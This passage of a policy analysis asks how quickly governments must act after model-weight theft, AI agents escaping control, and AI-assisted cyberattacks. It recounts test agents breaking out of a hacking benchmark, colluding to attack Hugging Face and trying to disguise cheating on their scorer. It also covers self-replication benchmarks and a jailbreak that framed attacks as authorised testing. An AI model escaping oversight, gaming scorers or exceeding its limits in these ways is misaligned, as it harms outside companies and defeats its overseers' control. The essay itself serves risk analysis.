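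Some developers have since tried to slow the transfer itself. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. At one megabit a second, a thief would need about three months to copy a terabyte. A company serving millions of customers must send out far more data than that, so its real limit will be higher, and a thief could hide within the permitted traffic. Even so, cutting the outgoing speed to a hundredth gives defenders a hundred times as long to respond. No official could gain that much time by deciding faster after the theft. Brown and colleagues warn that a thief can take back much of this time by compressing the weights.

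Politicians have mostly asked for information. In April 2026, US senators wrote to nine AI companies to ask whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for notifying the government of security threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the letters also asked how companies vet and monitor employees with privileged access. At the end of September, Representative Ro Khanna asked five companies for records of every known attempt to access their weights illegally. He warned that China could erase the American lead in AI with a single click. The theft may indeed take only minutes, but the thief still has to put the model to use.

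### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

As of mid-November 2026, no company had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that the public knows of only a few cases of malicious actors stealing any model's weights. The small number of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because a successful thief may leave no obvious trace and a state that had a rival's best model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

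The nearest case is a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that Fireworks discovered the misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October. The company first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November it disclosed that the intruder had reached incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) doesn't say whose models they were. Fireworks specialises in open models, whose weights anyone can download, so the intruder may have taken customised versions of files that were already public.

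Fireworks took 34 days from discovering the intrusion to disclosing that it had affected model weights. A government that learned of the breach on the first day would have heard about misused passwords, but not about a stolen model.

In July, independent researchers also gained access to a private OpenAI software repository. They used Claude to break into a server that hosted OpenAI's discussion forum, and found login tokens that also worked on employees' ChatGPT accounts, one of which let them read files in the repository. People familiar with the repository told Mint that it held valuable algorithms but probably not the weights. The researchers stopped and reported what they had found, and OpenAI revoked the tokens, but a hostile intruder could have kept going.

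Many accusations of model theft concern distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's model. In September the NSA, FBI and CISA said that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation copies some of a model's abilities but not its weights. It requires a large number of queries, so the developer can interrupt it by blocking the accounts that send them.

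### Two earlier leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the web forum 4chan. The files, about 220 gigabytes in total, spread through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't delete those that people had already downloaded. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that could run the smallest model on a laptop.

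US senators wrote to Meta about the leak of LLaMA's weights in June, three months after it happened and too late to contain it. The delay mattered little because LLaMA was too weak to be very dangerous. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, whose weights almost anyone could download. The leak is good evidence of how quickly people copy a published model, but very weak evidence of how quickly they could do serious harm with a powerful one.

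In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing dangerous hacking tools that it had obtained from the National Security Agency, including some files from 2013. The Washington Post later reported that after the agency learned of the theft, it told Microsoft about a weakness in Windows that one of the tools exploited. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April. The WannaCry attack of 12 May used the tool to spread to computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch.

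Nobody got the tools back, but the warning gave the owners of Windows computers a month to protect themselves before the tool became public and another four weeks before the attack. If the agency had delayed its warning by a day, Microsoft would probably have lost about a day of preparation, but with a two-month delay, criminals might have had the tool before any fix existed.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because each tool relied on particular weaknesses and stopped working on computers where those had been repaired. Thieves could use a stolen model to look for new weaknesses after defenders had repaired the old ones. But the developer still has the original and can use it to look for the same weaknesses first.

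### The actions that remain

Most of the remaining actions don't need a government in the first hours.

| Action | Who can take it | Useful until | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut an unfinished transfer | Developer or its cloud provider | The thief has enough of the file to use | Useless if an insider carries out a drive |
| Seize an intermediate server | Hosting company or police | The thief makes another copy | Needs cooperation if the server is abroad |
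| Revoke exposed credentials | Developer and its suppliers | The thief uses them or creates new ones | Doesn't affect the stolen file |
| Warn those the model could harm | Developer or government | An attack reaches them | They need something practical to do |
| Watch large computing providers | Cloud companies, perhaps under government orders | The thief stops renting hardware | Misses a thief with a private data centre |
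| Apply diplomatic pressure | Governments | The thief publishes the file | Works only on a state, or on a thief whom a state can control |
| Speed up defences | Developers, software companies and infrastructure operators | Defenders have caught up with the model's abilities | Slow where systems are old |

Using emergency powers to seize a server helps only if the thief has not yet copied the weights elsewhere. Thieves often send stolen files to a rented computer first and collect them later. If that computer is in a friendly country, its owner or the police could disconnect it the same day. But at 10 gigabits a second a thief can make a second copy in 13 minutes, so the thief would have to be careless, waiting for a buyer or using a slow connection.

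Revoking credentials is also urgent, because intruders often reuse them. According to David's timeline, someone used compromised credentials to reach Uber's data on 7 October, the day after Fireworks discovered that its own credentials had been misused. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connection. Uber traces its breach to Fireworks, although no public statement confirms that one intruder was behind the whole series. A phone call to Uber on 6 October might have prevented the breach and would have required no new law.

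Criminals can profit from an AI model by stealing access to it, without stealing the weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes gangs that hijack companies' accounts and resell access to the models. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and some victims lost $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Revoking access ends the harm in these cases, but it can't stop a gang that has its own copy of the weights.

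The identity of the thief matters more once the copy is complete. A gang probably has to rent computers and collect payments, so cloud companies and the police have some chance of finding it. A cloud company can't just search for the stolen file, because the thief can encrypt it, but it can check who is renting an unusual amount of hardware and how they pay. A state with its own data centres can avoid this scrutiny, and may have little interest in selling access to the model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia lacks the hardware and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. It would be more likely to use the model secretly, perhaps for hacking or AI research.

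Diplomacy might persuade a state that stole the weights not to publish them or use them in certain ways. Officials would first need good evidence that the state was responsible, and they could hardly verify a promise to delete the file. Governments could also attack the computers holding the weights, but this could provoke retaliation and miss a copy. Wasil and colleagues, in their scenario of a stolen model, suggest disrupting the suspected attacker's operations *before* the theft, when this could still prevent it.

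Hours matter most when the thief is an insider, because the company knows the employee's name and address, and the police may be able to stop him before he hands over the drive or boards a plane. They can do this under ordinary criminal law if the company calls them. But insiders can also go unnoticed for a long time. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022, and prosecutors did not announce charges until March 2024.

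If a thief publishes the weights, seizing servers, watching cloud companies and negotiating become nearly pointless. Warnings and stronger defences become more urgent because many more people can run the model. Ordering the developer to switch off its own copy could be harmful at this stage, because the thief's copy would keep running while defenders would lose their best tool for finding out what the model can do.

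### Does haste still pay after the copy is complete?

The best argument for acting quickly is that a thief can't use a large model immediately. He first needs suitable computers and software. Anyone who stops him before he has them may prevent all the harm, but after that the authorities can only reduce it.

This argument is stronger for some uses than others. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so two could probably run one copy of a one-terabyte model. A thief with money might rent them the same day. One copy could be enough to attack a few companies, but running thousands of copies or training a more powerful successor would take a large data centre, which is much harder to obtain and to hide. The thief might also spend days or weeks reconstructing the code that runs the weights, or only hours if he copied the developer's software repository too.

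However, an early interruption may not last. If a cloud company closes the thief's account on the second day, he still has the file and can open another account elsewhere. Closing the account delays him, which helps if defenders use the time, but it doesn't remove the danger.

The best argument against haste is that misuse takes time to cause harm. An engineered pandemic, one of the threats Ortega considers, could start killing people within weeks of the first infection, and the thief would need time before that to make the pathogen. A government that spent two days checking its evidence before warning hospitals would therefore lose only a small part of the time available. A cyberattack can do its damage within hours, but the attack may begin long after the theft.

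Some actions can't wait, even though the harm may be weeks away, because the last chance to seize the only copy of the weights may pass within hours. If the thief plans to publish the weights, officials have only until publication to stop him.

I think the argument against haste is stronger for most of what governments can do. It helps to issue warnings, begin diplomacy and strengthen defences a day sooner, but an hour makes little difference. Cutting connections and revoking credentials is urgent, but that is work for developers and their suppliers. Governments do need to act within hours when a known insider still has the drive with the weights, or when police can reach a server that may hold the only stolen copy. For these cases, they need an officer on duty who understands the report and a judge who can sign a warrant at night.

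The most useful evidence would be the time between a theft and the thief's first successful use of the model. Developers could measure part of this in an exercise by asking a skilled team to run an unfamiliar model on rented computers, given its weights but not its software. Participating cloud companies could learn whether their staff noticed. If the team succeeded within an afternoon, planning to stop a thief before first use would achieve little, and governments should spend the money on prevention and defence instead. If the team needed several weeks, officials would usually have time to investigate before acting.

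The value of emergency powers also depends on how quickly an action's chance of success falls. Suppose the police could seize the only copy in 30% of cases if they acted within six hours and in 28% if they acted within three days. Emergency powers would then add very little. If the chance fell from 30% to 2% over the same period, they could help a great deal. The records of attempted thefts that Khanna requested could provide a first estimate, if companies noted when each attempt began, when someone detected it and how much of the file had left by then.

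## How quickly an AI agent acting outside human control must be stopped

An AI agent that has broken its operator's limits is already running, whereas someone who steals model weights still has to find hardware to run them. The agent might copy itself onto machines its operator can't reach before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher reserves containment for cases where regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. Where it is impossible, he would rely on investments that limit what the system can attack. Containment therefore has to happen before regaining control becomes impossible. The time available depends on how fast the agent spreads, how much computing power it needs and how soon somebody detects it.

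### The speeds that published scenarios assume

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works on the future of AI. It found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. It rated each scenario on severity and on persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. Because disasters that last longer usually cost more, it used the same cost figure for both ratings. This is a sensible way to rank disasters, but a fast catastrophe and a slow one with the same cost get the same rating, so an official can't use the ratings to tell whether there would be hours or months to intervene.

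RAND's work makes assumptions about detection, which Somani and colleagues say depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring. They warn that a system could gain resources before anyone notices, but this describes only the order of events, which could take an afternoon or a year. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND has run four times, in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council met to recommend an American response. Such an exercise can show how officials reach a decision, but not how fast a real threat would move, because its designers choose the speed.

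The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* calls a gradual loss of control most likely, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. If so, officials would have far longer than hours to act, though they might struggle to tell when the emergency had begun.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues got two openly available models to start a working copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The researchers supplied the computer, so the models didn't have to pay for hardware or escape notice. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes examined how agents might do both in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). They assumed that escaped agents could buy computing power with the proceeds of online crime, and they found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents.

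In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. RepliBench tests whether a model can obtain resources, copy weights out of a secured system, install them on new computers and remain there. The best model at the time had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. It struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. Current models are probably better. But the tests measure whether a model can perform each step in a simplified setting, and a government would also need to know how fast the copies multiply.

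### What a doubling time implies

If the number of copies doubles every *d* hours, a delay of *t* hours multiplies it by 2 to the power *t/d*. The table applies this to four doubling times. The last column shows how long one copy would take to become 4,096 (twelve doublings).

| Copies double every | One hour's delay | One day's delay | 4,096 copies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 times as many | 17 million times as many | 12 hours |
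| 6 hours | 12% more | 16 times as many | 3 days |
| 1 day | 3% more | 2 times as many | 12 days |
| 7 days | 0.4% more | 10% more | 12 weeks |

If the number of copies of an AI agent doubles every six hours, an official who waits a day for better evidence faces 16 times as many. If it doubles every seven days, waiting a day adds about 10%, and the official would usually be right to wait. Nobody has measured the doubling time of an AI agent outside human control, so nobody knows which case applies.

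A large AI model would probably spread more slowly than the fastest malicious software, because it is much bigger and needs expensive hardware to run. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was only 376 bytes long. The number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. A one-terabyte model can take hours to send, and each copy might then need 16 leading chips. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, one copy costs about $1,150 a day and 4,096 copies cost $4.7 million a day. Stealing $100,000 worth of computing a day, on the scale of the account fraud that Google's investigators have seen, would support fewer than 90 copies.

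An agent could multiply much faster by copying only the small program that sends requests to the model. But those copies would be the easiest to stop, because they would all still depend on the developer's servers. The developer could cut them off together if it knew about them and was willing to act.

Fast growth also makes early detection more important than a fast decision. Suppose the available hardware can run at most 4,096 copies and nobody notices them for eleven and a half days, which is how long OpenAI took in the case below. If the number of copies doubles every six hours, growth stops more than a week before detection, and another day's delay adds no copies. If it doubles every seven days, there are about three copies at detection and slightly more a day later. The extra day matters most when the doubling time is about 25 hours, and even then it only doubles the number of copies.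 A delay of hours in the official decision can make a large difference only if the copies multiply quickly and somebody detects them early.

Shutting down most of the copies might not be enough. If officials shut down 99.9% of 4,096 copies, about four would remain. If those four doubled every six hours, they could grow back to 4,096 in two and a half days. A slower operation that found every copy would be better than a quick one that missed a few, unless the copies were doing serious damage in the meantime.

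### The Hugging Face breach

The best evidence about real agents comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a collection of software weaknesses to exploit, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Times are in UTC.

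| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a misbehaving test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software server, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet from the rebuilt server |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Earliest action that Hugging Face later recovered |
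| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract internal data from a Hugging Face machine |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on one |
| 12 July, early | Agents can alter groups of Hugging Face's machines |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reveals new agent activity inside OpenAI |
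| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute. Most failed, according to Fortune (2026). The successful ones gave the agents passwords and keys, some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Adrien Carreira, who worked on its report, told Fortune that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

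Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and they warn that those systems made errors. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so it doesn't independently confirm the company's account of its response.

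### Was it really under 13 hours?

OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to high-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The published times are consistent with this. The agents first ran commands at 16:07 on 11 July, so 13 hours ended at 05:07 on 12 July. OpenAI dates the first changes to those groups of machines only to "early on July 12", so outsiders can't check the figure exactly. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) repeats the figure, but its timeline comes from a talk by OpenAI, so it isn't independent confirmation.

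The figure depends on the starting point and the standard used. Around midnight, about eight hours after their first command, the agents had administrator-level access to one group of machines, though they could only view its contents. The climb took about a day from the first data leak and about three days from the first action that Hugging Face recovered. Some of the times are also uncertain by hours. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, according to Hugging Face's record, the agents were running commands with full privileges on an outside company's sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code execution on what seems to be the same system to 08:30.

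Thirteen hours is therefore a fair measure of how fast the agents moved once they could run commands inside Hugging Face. It underestimates the time available to stop them, because the best opportunities came earlier.

### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems. Its AI-assisted monitoring linked the warning signs, and its staff cut network access, closed the weaknesses, rebuilt machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. The company's disclosure doesn't include the time of the first alert, so the speed of its response is unclear. The last recovered action came about 46 hours after the agents began running commands there. The agents gained most of their access over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

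The attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut access. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified. METR doesn't know why. But the remaining agents still did damage and downloaded private source code early on 13 July.

Cutting the connection protected Hugging Face but did not stop any of the agents. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and on 19 July they were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the first alert that day. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took full control of a machine and created an administrator account. An automatic halt triggered by the alert might have prevented this. But OpenAI didn't know at first that the activity came from ExploitGym, so the halt would have had to cover many other tests too.

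A complete shutdown took much longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving that family of models, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI owned the hardware and already wanted to stop the models, so an emergency order would still have depended on its staff finding the forgotten version.

### Whether a government could have changed the outcome

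A government could have prevented the attack if it had acted days earlier. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in the test were using an internal server to communicate and reach other systems, but advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over that server. An order that day to suspend the tests would have come more than five days before the first data leak at Hugging Face, so officials would have had time to hear both sides. But they would have needed to know about an incident that had apparently harmed nobody outside OpenAI, and to recognise its importance better than OpenAI did.

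Supporters of emergency powers need a clear example of an operator that knows about an incident and lets it continue. The decision on 27 June is closer to that than the Fable 5 dispute is. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But its staff had found misbehaviour inside a test, and its leaders didn't grasp how the agents were cooperating. OpenAI seems to have failed because it misunderstood the incident, and an official reading the same alert could easily have made the same mistake.

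Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, an emergency order would have been much less useful. Nobody knew whose model was attacking, so officials could not have told OpenAI to switch it off. Hugging Face could disconnect its own network without permission.

The case for government involvement is strongest for the period between 13 and 19 July. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over such a server on 5 July. On 17 July (16 July in Willison's timeline), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An agency with evidence from both companies might have connected the two incidents and prompted OpenAI to halt the tests before the intrusion of 19 July. This depends on when Hugging Face found the server's name, which isn't public. The agency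 would have needed prompt reports and competent analysts, but not emergency powers, because it would have had up to six days. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack by 16 July, but neither company credits the authorities with making the connection.

### Agents that wanted a test score

People who trust operators can point out that Hugging Face contained several hundred cooperating agents without a government order. This is a good example for their side, although the agents had already taken a lot by then. The counterargument is that these agents weren't trying to survive, so they had no need to seek money or make backup copies of themselves. OpenAI's report gives no sign that model weights left its computers.

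Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR thinks they were more focused on learning how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were trying to disguise their cheating. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, adds that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. They wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them.

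The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that agents can break into a well-run company quickly, but it is very little evidence of how fast a system trying to avoid shutdown would spread. Such a system would choose different targets. It might look for unmonitored computing power instead of attacking Hugging Face, or stay quiet for weeks. One of the investigators still calls the breach "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

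The breach provides one measurement of growth. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first post, which implies that membership doubled about every hour at first. But the agents were only recruiting others that OpenAI had already launched, so the group could not grow beyond that number, and the attack weakened when many runs ended. Copies running on stolen hardware would not have stopped when those runs did.

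Even without a wish to survive, the agents left behind keys and code from their break-in. On 19 July, agents using a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's server. Ending every run on 13 July would have stopped the first agents but left the keys and code for later ones. Investigators need time to find such tools before anyone restarts the tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests in July suggest that the misbehaviour wasn't limited to OpenAI's experiment. With safeguards off, the institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Most unsanctioned actions would presumably be much less serious than breaking into a company. But a developer that launched 10,000 similar runs could expect about 800 to include some unsanctioned action, so software would have to sort through them first.

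OpenAI has some evidence that software could do this. Its customer-facing review system, which is designed to check risky actions before they take effect, flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript from the attack that it was tested on. These results are preliminary and come from the company responsible. The system also wasn't running during the attack, so the agents had no reason to evade it.

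### Measuring the missing speed

Researchers could estimate how quickly the number of copies of an agent would double without releasing one. They could build a sealed network with simulated cloud companies, payment systems and security staff, and tell an agent to keep as many copies of itself running as possible. They would record how long each new copy took to obtain hardware and start another, and how soon the security staff noticed. A doubling time of several days, even under conditions that favoured the agent, would be strong evidence against planning for a response within hours. If the number doubled every few hours, that would favour automatic halts and a duty officer with the power to cut off computing, especially if the security staff usually noticed while there were only a handful of copies.

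Such a test would measure whether an agent can spread, but an agent that can might never try. METR's review left open whether the July agents would have behaved worse under other circumstances. Investigators could put the same model in a copy of the original environment, announce a shutdown and see whether any agent tried to move elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI has restricted access to the model that led the attack, so the experiment would need OpenAI's agreement.

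Developers can measure now how long it would take them to stop a model. An auditor could name a model without warning and ask the company to halt every running copy, including old versions and experiments, then search for any it had missed. If the company needed ten days to find the last copy, as OpenAI did in July, it could not comply even if a minister had the power to order a shutdown within an hour.

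## Whether AI-driven cyberattacks leave defenders less time

Criminals and spies now deliberately use AI systems to attack computers, whereas nobody told the agents that broke into Hugging Face to attack it. People who want governments to respond faster often quote security companies' figures, such as 29 minutes or 22 seconds, as the time defenders have left. These figures measure different things, and neither is the time a government has to respond.

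### Three intervals

| Interval | From | To | In 2025 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploitation | Release of a patch | First attack using the flaw | Mean of −7 days | 5 days (2023), 63 days (2018–19) |
| Breakout time | First entry | Spread to a second computer | Average of 29 minutes | 48 minutes (2024), 98 minutes (2021) |
| Dwell time | First entry | Discovery | Median of 14 days | 11 days (2024), 146 days (2015) |

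The 2025 figures for exploitation and dwell time come from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time. The older figures come from earlier Mandiant studies, Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) and a news article that Fixed Intel reposted.

A time to exploitation of −7 days means that, on average, attackers used a flaw a week before a patch existed. But a few extreme cases can lower a mean considerably. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days, even though patching within five days would have helped with nine of the ten. CrowdStrike's finding that attackers exploited 42% of flaws before public disclosure (presumably counting only exploited flaws) is more useful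 here. No patching deadline would have helped against those first attacks, but defenders had at least some time to address the other 58%.

CrowdStrike's average breakout time covers intrusions by criminals but not by spies. It also necessarily excludes intrusions that defenders stopped on the first computer, so it doesn't show how often defenders succeed. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion attackers began taking data within four minutes of getting in.

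Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which might install ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Kutscher reports that the 22 seconds is the median time before this hand-off in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. This hurts defenders who used to ignore minor alerts, but the second group still needs time to do its damage.

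Dwell time, the time between a break-in and its detection, has risen slightly since 2023. The median for espionage was 122 days. An attacker can therefore spread within half an hour and still go unnoticed for weeks or months. If a victim discovers an intruder after 14 days, responding an hour sooner shortens the intruder's stay by about 0.3%.

Both companies draw these numbers from their own work. Mandiant's clients mostly call it in because they suspect a serious attack, so they aren't typical of all organisations. Both companies sell fast detection and response, so they profit when customers believe that minutes matter. However, Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches directly resulted from AI, a conclusion that doesn't help it sell protection against AI.

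### How much of the speed comes from AI

Average breakout time halved between 2021 and 2024, before AI agents could carry out most of an attack, so AI is unlikely to explain most of that drop. CrowdStrike links the later drop to AI and reports that attackers who use AI increased their operations by 89% in 2025. But an increase in operations doesn't necessarily mean that AI made those attackers faster.

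Anthropic disclosed the best-known case in November 2025. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people intervened at only four to six decisions per target. The attackers had split the operation into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing authorised security testing. At its peak, Claude made several requests a second.

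Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and took ten days to investigate and disrupt it, banning accounts as it found them. An emergency order would have added little, because Anthropic would still have had to identify the attackers' accounts.

Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Knutsson notes in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that Claude sometimes invented passwords or mistook public data for secrets, so the attackers had to check its claims. The figure of 80 to 90% also describes how much labour the attackers saved, not how much sooner they finished.

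In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a more direct test of what a model can do alone. Its simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16. However, the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

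The FBI's alert of 13 November 2026 concerns ARTEX, a free program that lets AI agents find weaknesses, break in and steal data with little human help. ARTEX's developer released it in July for authorised testing, and attackers were using it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that, according to the alert, some real intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công mạng* (2026) traces this figure to Microsoft data. "Some" may mean only the fastest few, and skilled people can also break in within hours.

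The AI hacking tool ARTEX seems to increase the number of attacks more than their success rate. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that one Chinese espionage group attacked more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. In another case, attackers targeted more than 2,250 customers of the software company ConnectWise, and investigators found at least 162 break-ins. The success rates were roughly 5% and 7%, though investigators may have missed some break-ins. The FBI also says that ARTEX creates noisy traffic, which gives defenders a chance to notice it.

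A shutdown order to an AI company would do little to stop ARTEX, because the program has no model of its own and can use Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and several others. The FBI found that attackers mostly choose Chinese models. If American officials made one AI company cut attackers off, the attackers could connect the program to another model. ARTEX's developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

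### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, helped by AI, found two flaws in it that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. PHP's maintainers planned to publish the flaws and the patches together in October, but some of the information leaked before then.

The timeline below combines Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026), The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) and Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026). Times are in UTC.

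| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers leak |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its working attack |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly records the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, about 05:00 | Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, turns on protections |
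| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's maintainers release the patches |
| 24 October | Researchers confirm a successful attack, on a decoy server |
| 26 October | A security company reports that attackers have taken over 24 firewalls |

Attackers therefore tried to exploit the flaws four days before disclosure, but nobody confirmed a successful attack until three days after it. The usual measure of time to exploitation can be much shorter if it counts attempts. Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the 45 minutes after the announcement and millions later, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*. Some of this traffic was probably harmless. In Fastly's data, about a third of the requests from tools named after the flaws were self-labelled as defensive checks.

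On 21 October the NSA and CISA told organisations to patch the PHP2Shell flaws immediately or take their systems offline. CISA said it had seen no exploitation yet, while the NSA expected attackers to use the flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* (2026). The FBI issued its own alert within hours. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) adds that Australia's cyber agency took down the website carrying its own guidance.

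This haste may not have prevented much. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that 12.4 million web services had moved to a safe version by 30 October and 29.6 million had not. The second number is probably too high, because some servers hide their version number or install the patch without changing it. Attackers still had millions of targets, yet three weeks after the patch ITPro knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The main obstacle seems to have been that the attack has to be adapted to each server. However, the services that governments took offline were more attractive targets than most, and filters like Cloudflare's may have protected many unpatched sites.

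Officials couldn't have known this on the first day, and even experts were unsure. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws and withdrew the claim two days later. Taking a website down for a day was a reasonable precaution, and operators could restore it once they had patched it.

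### Whether AI shortens the defenders' work too

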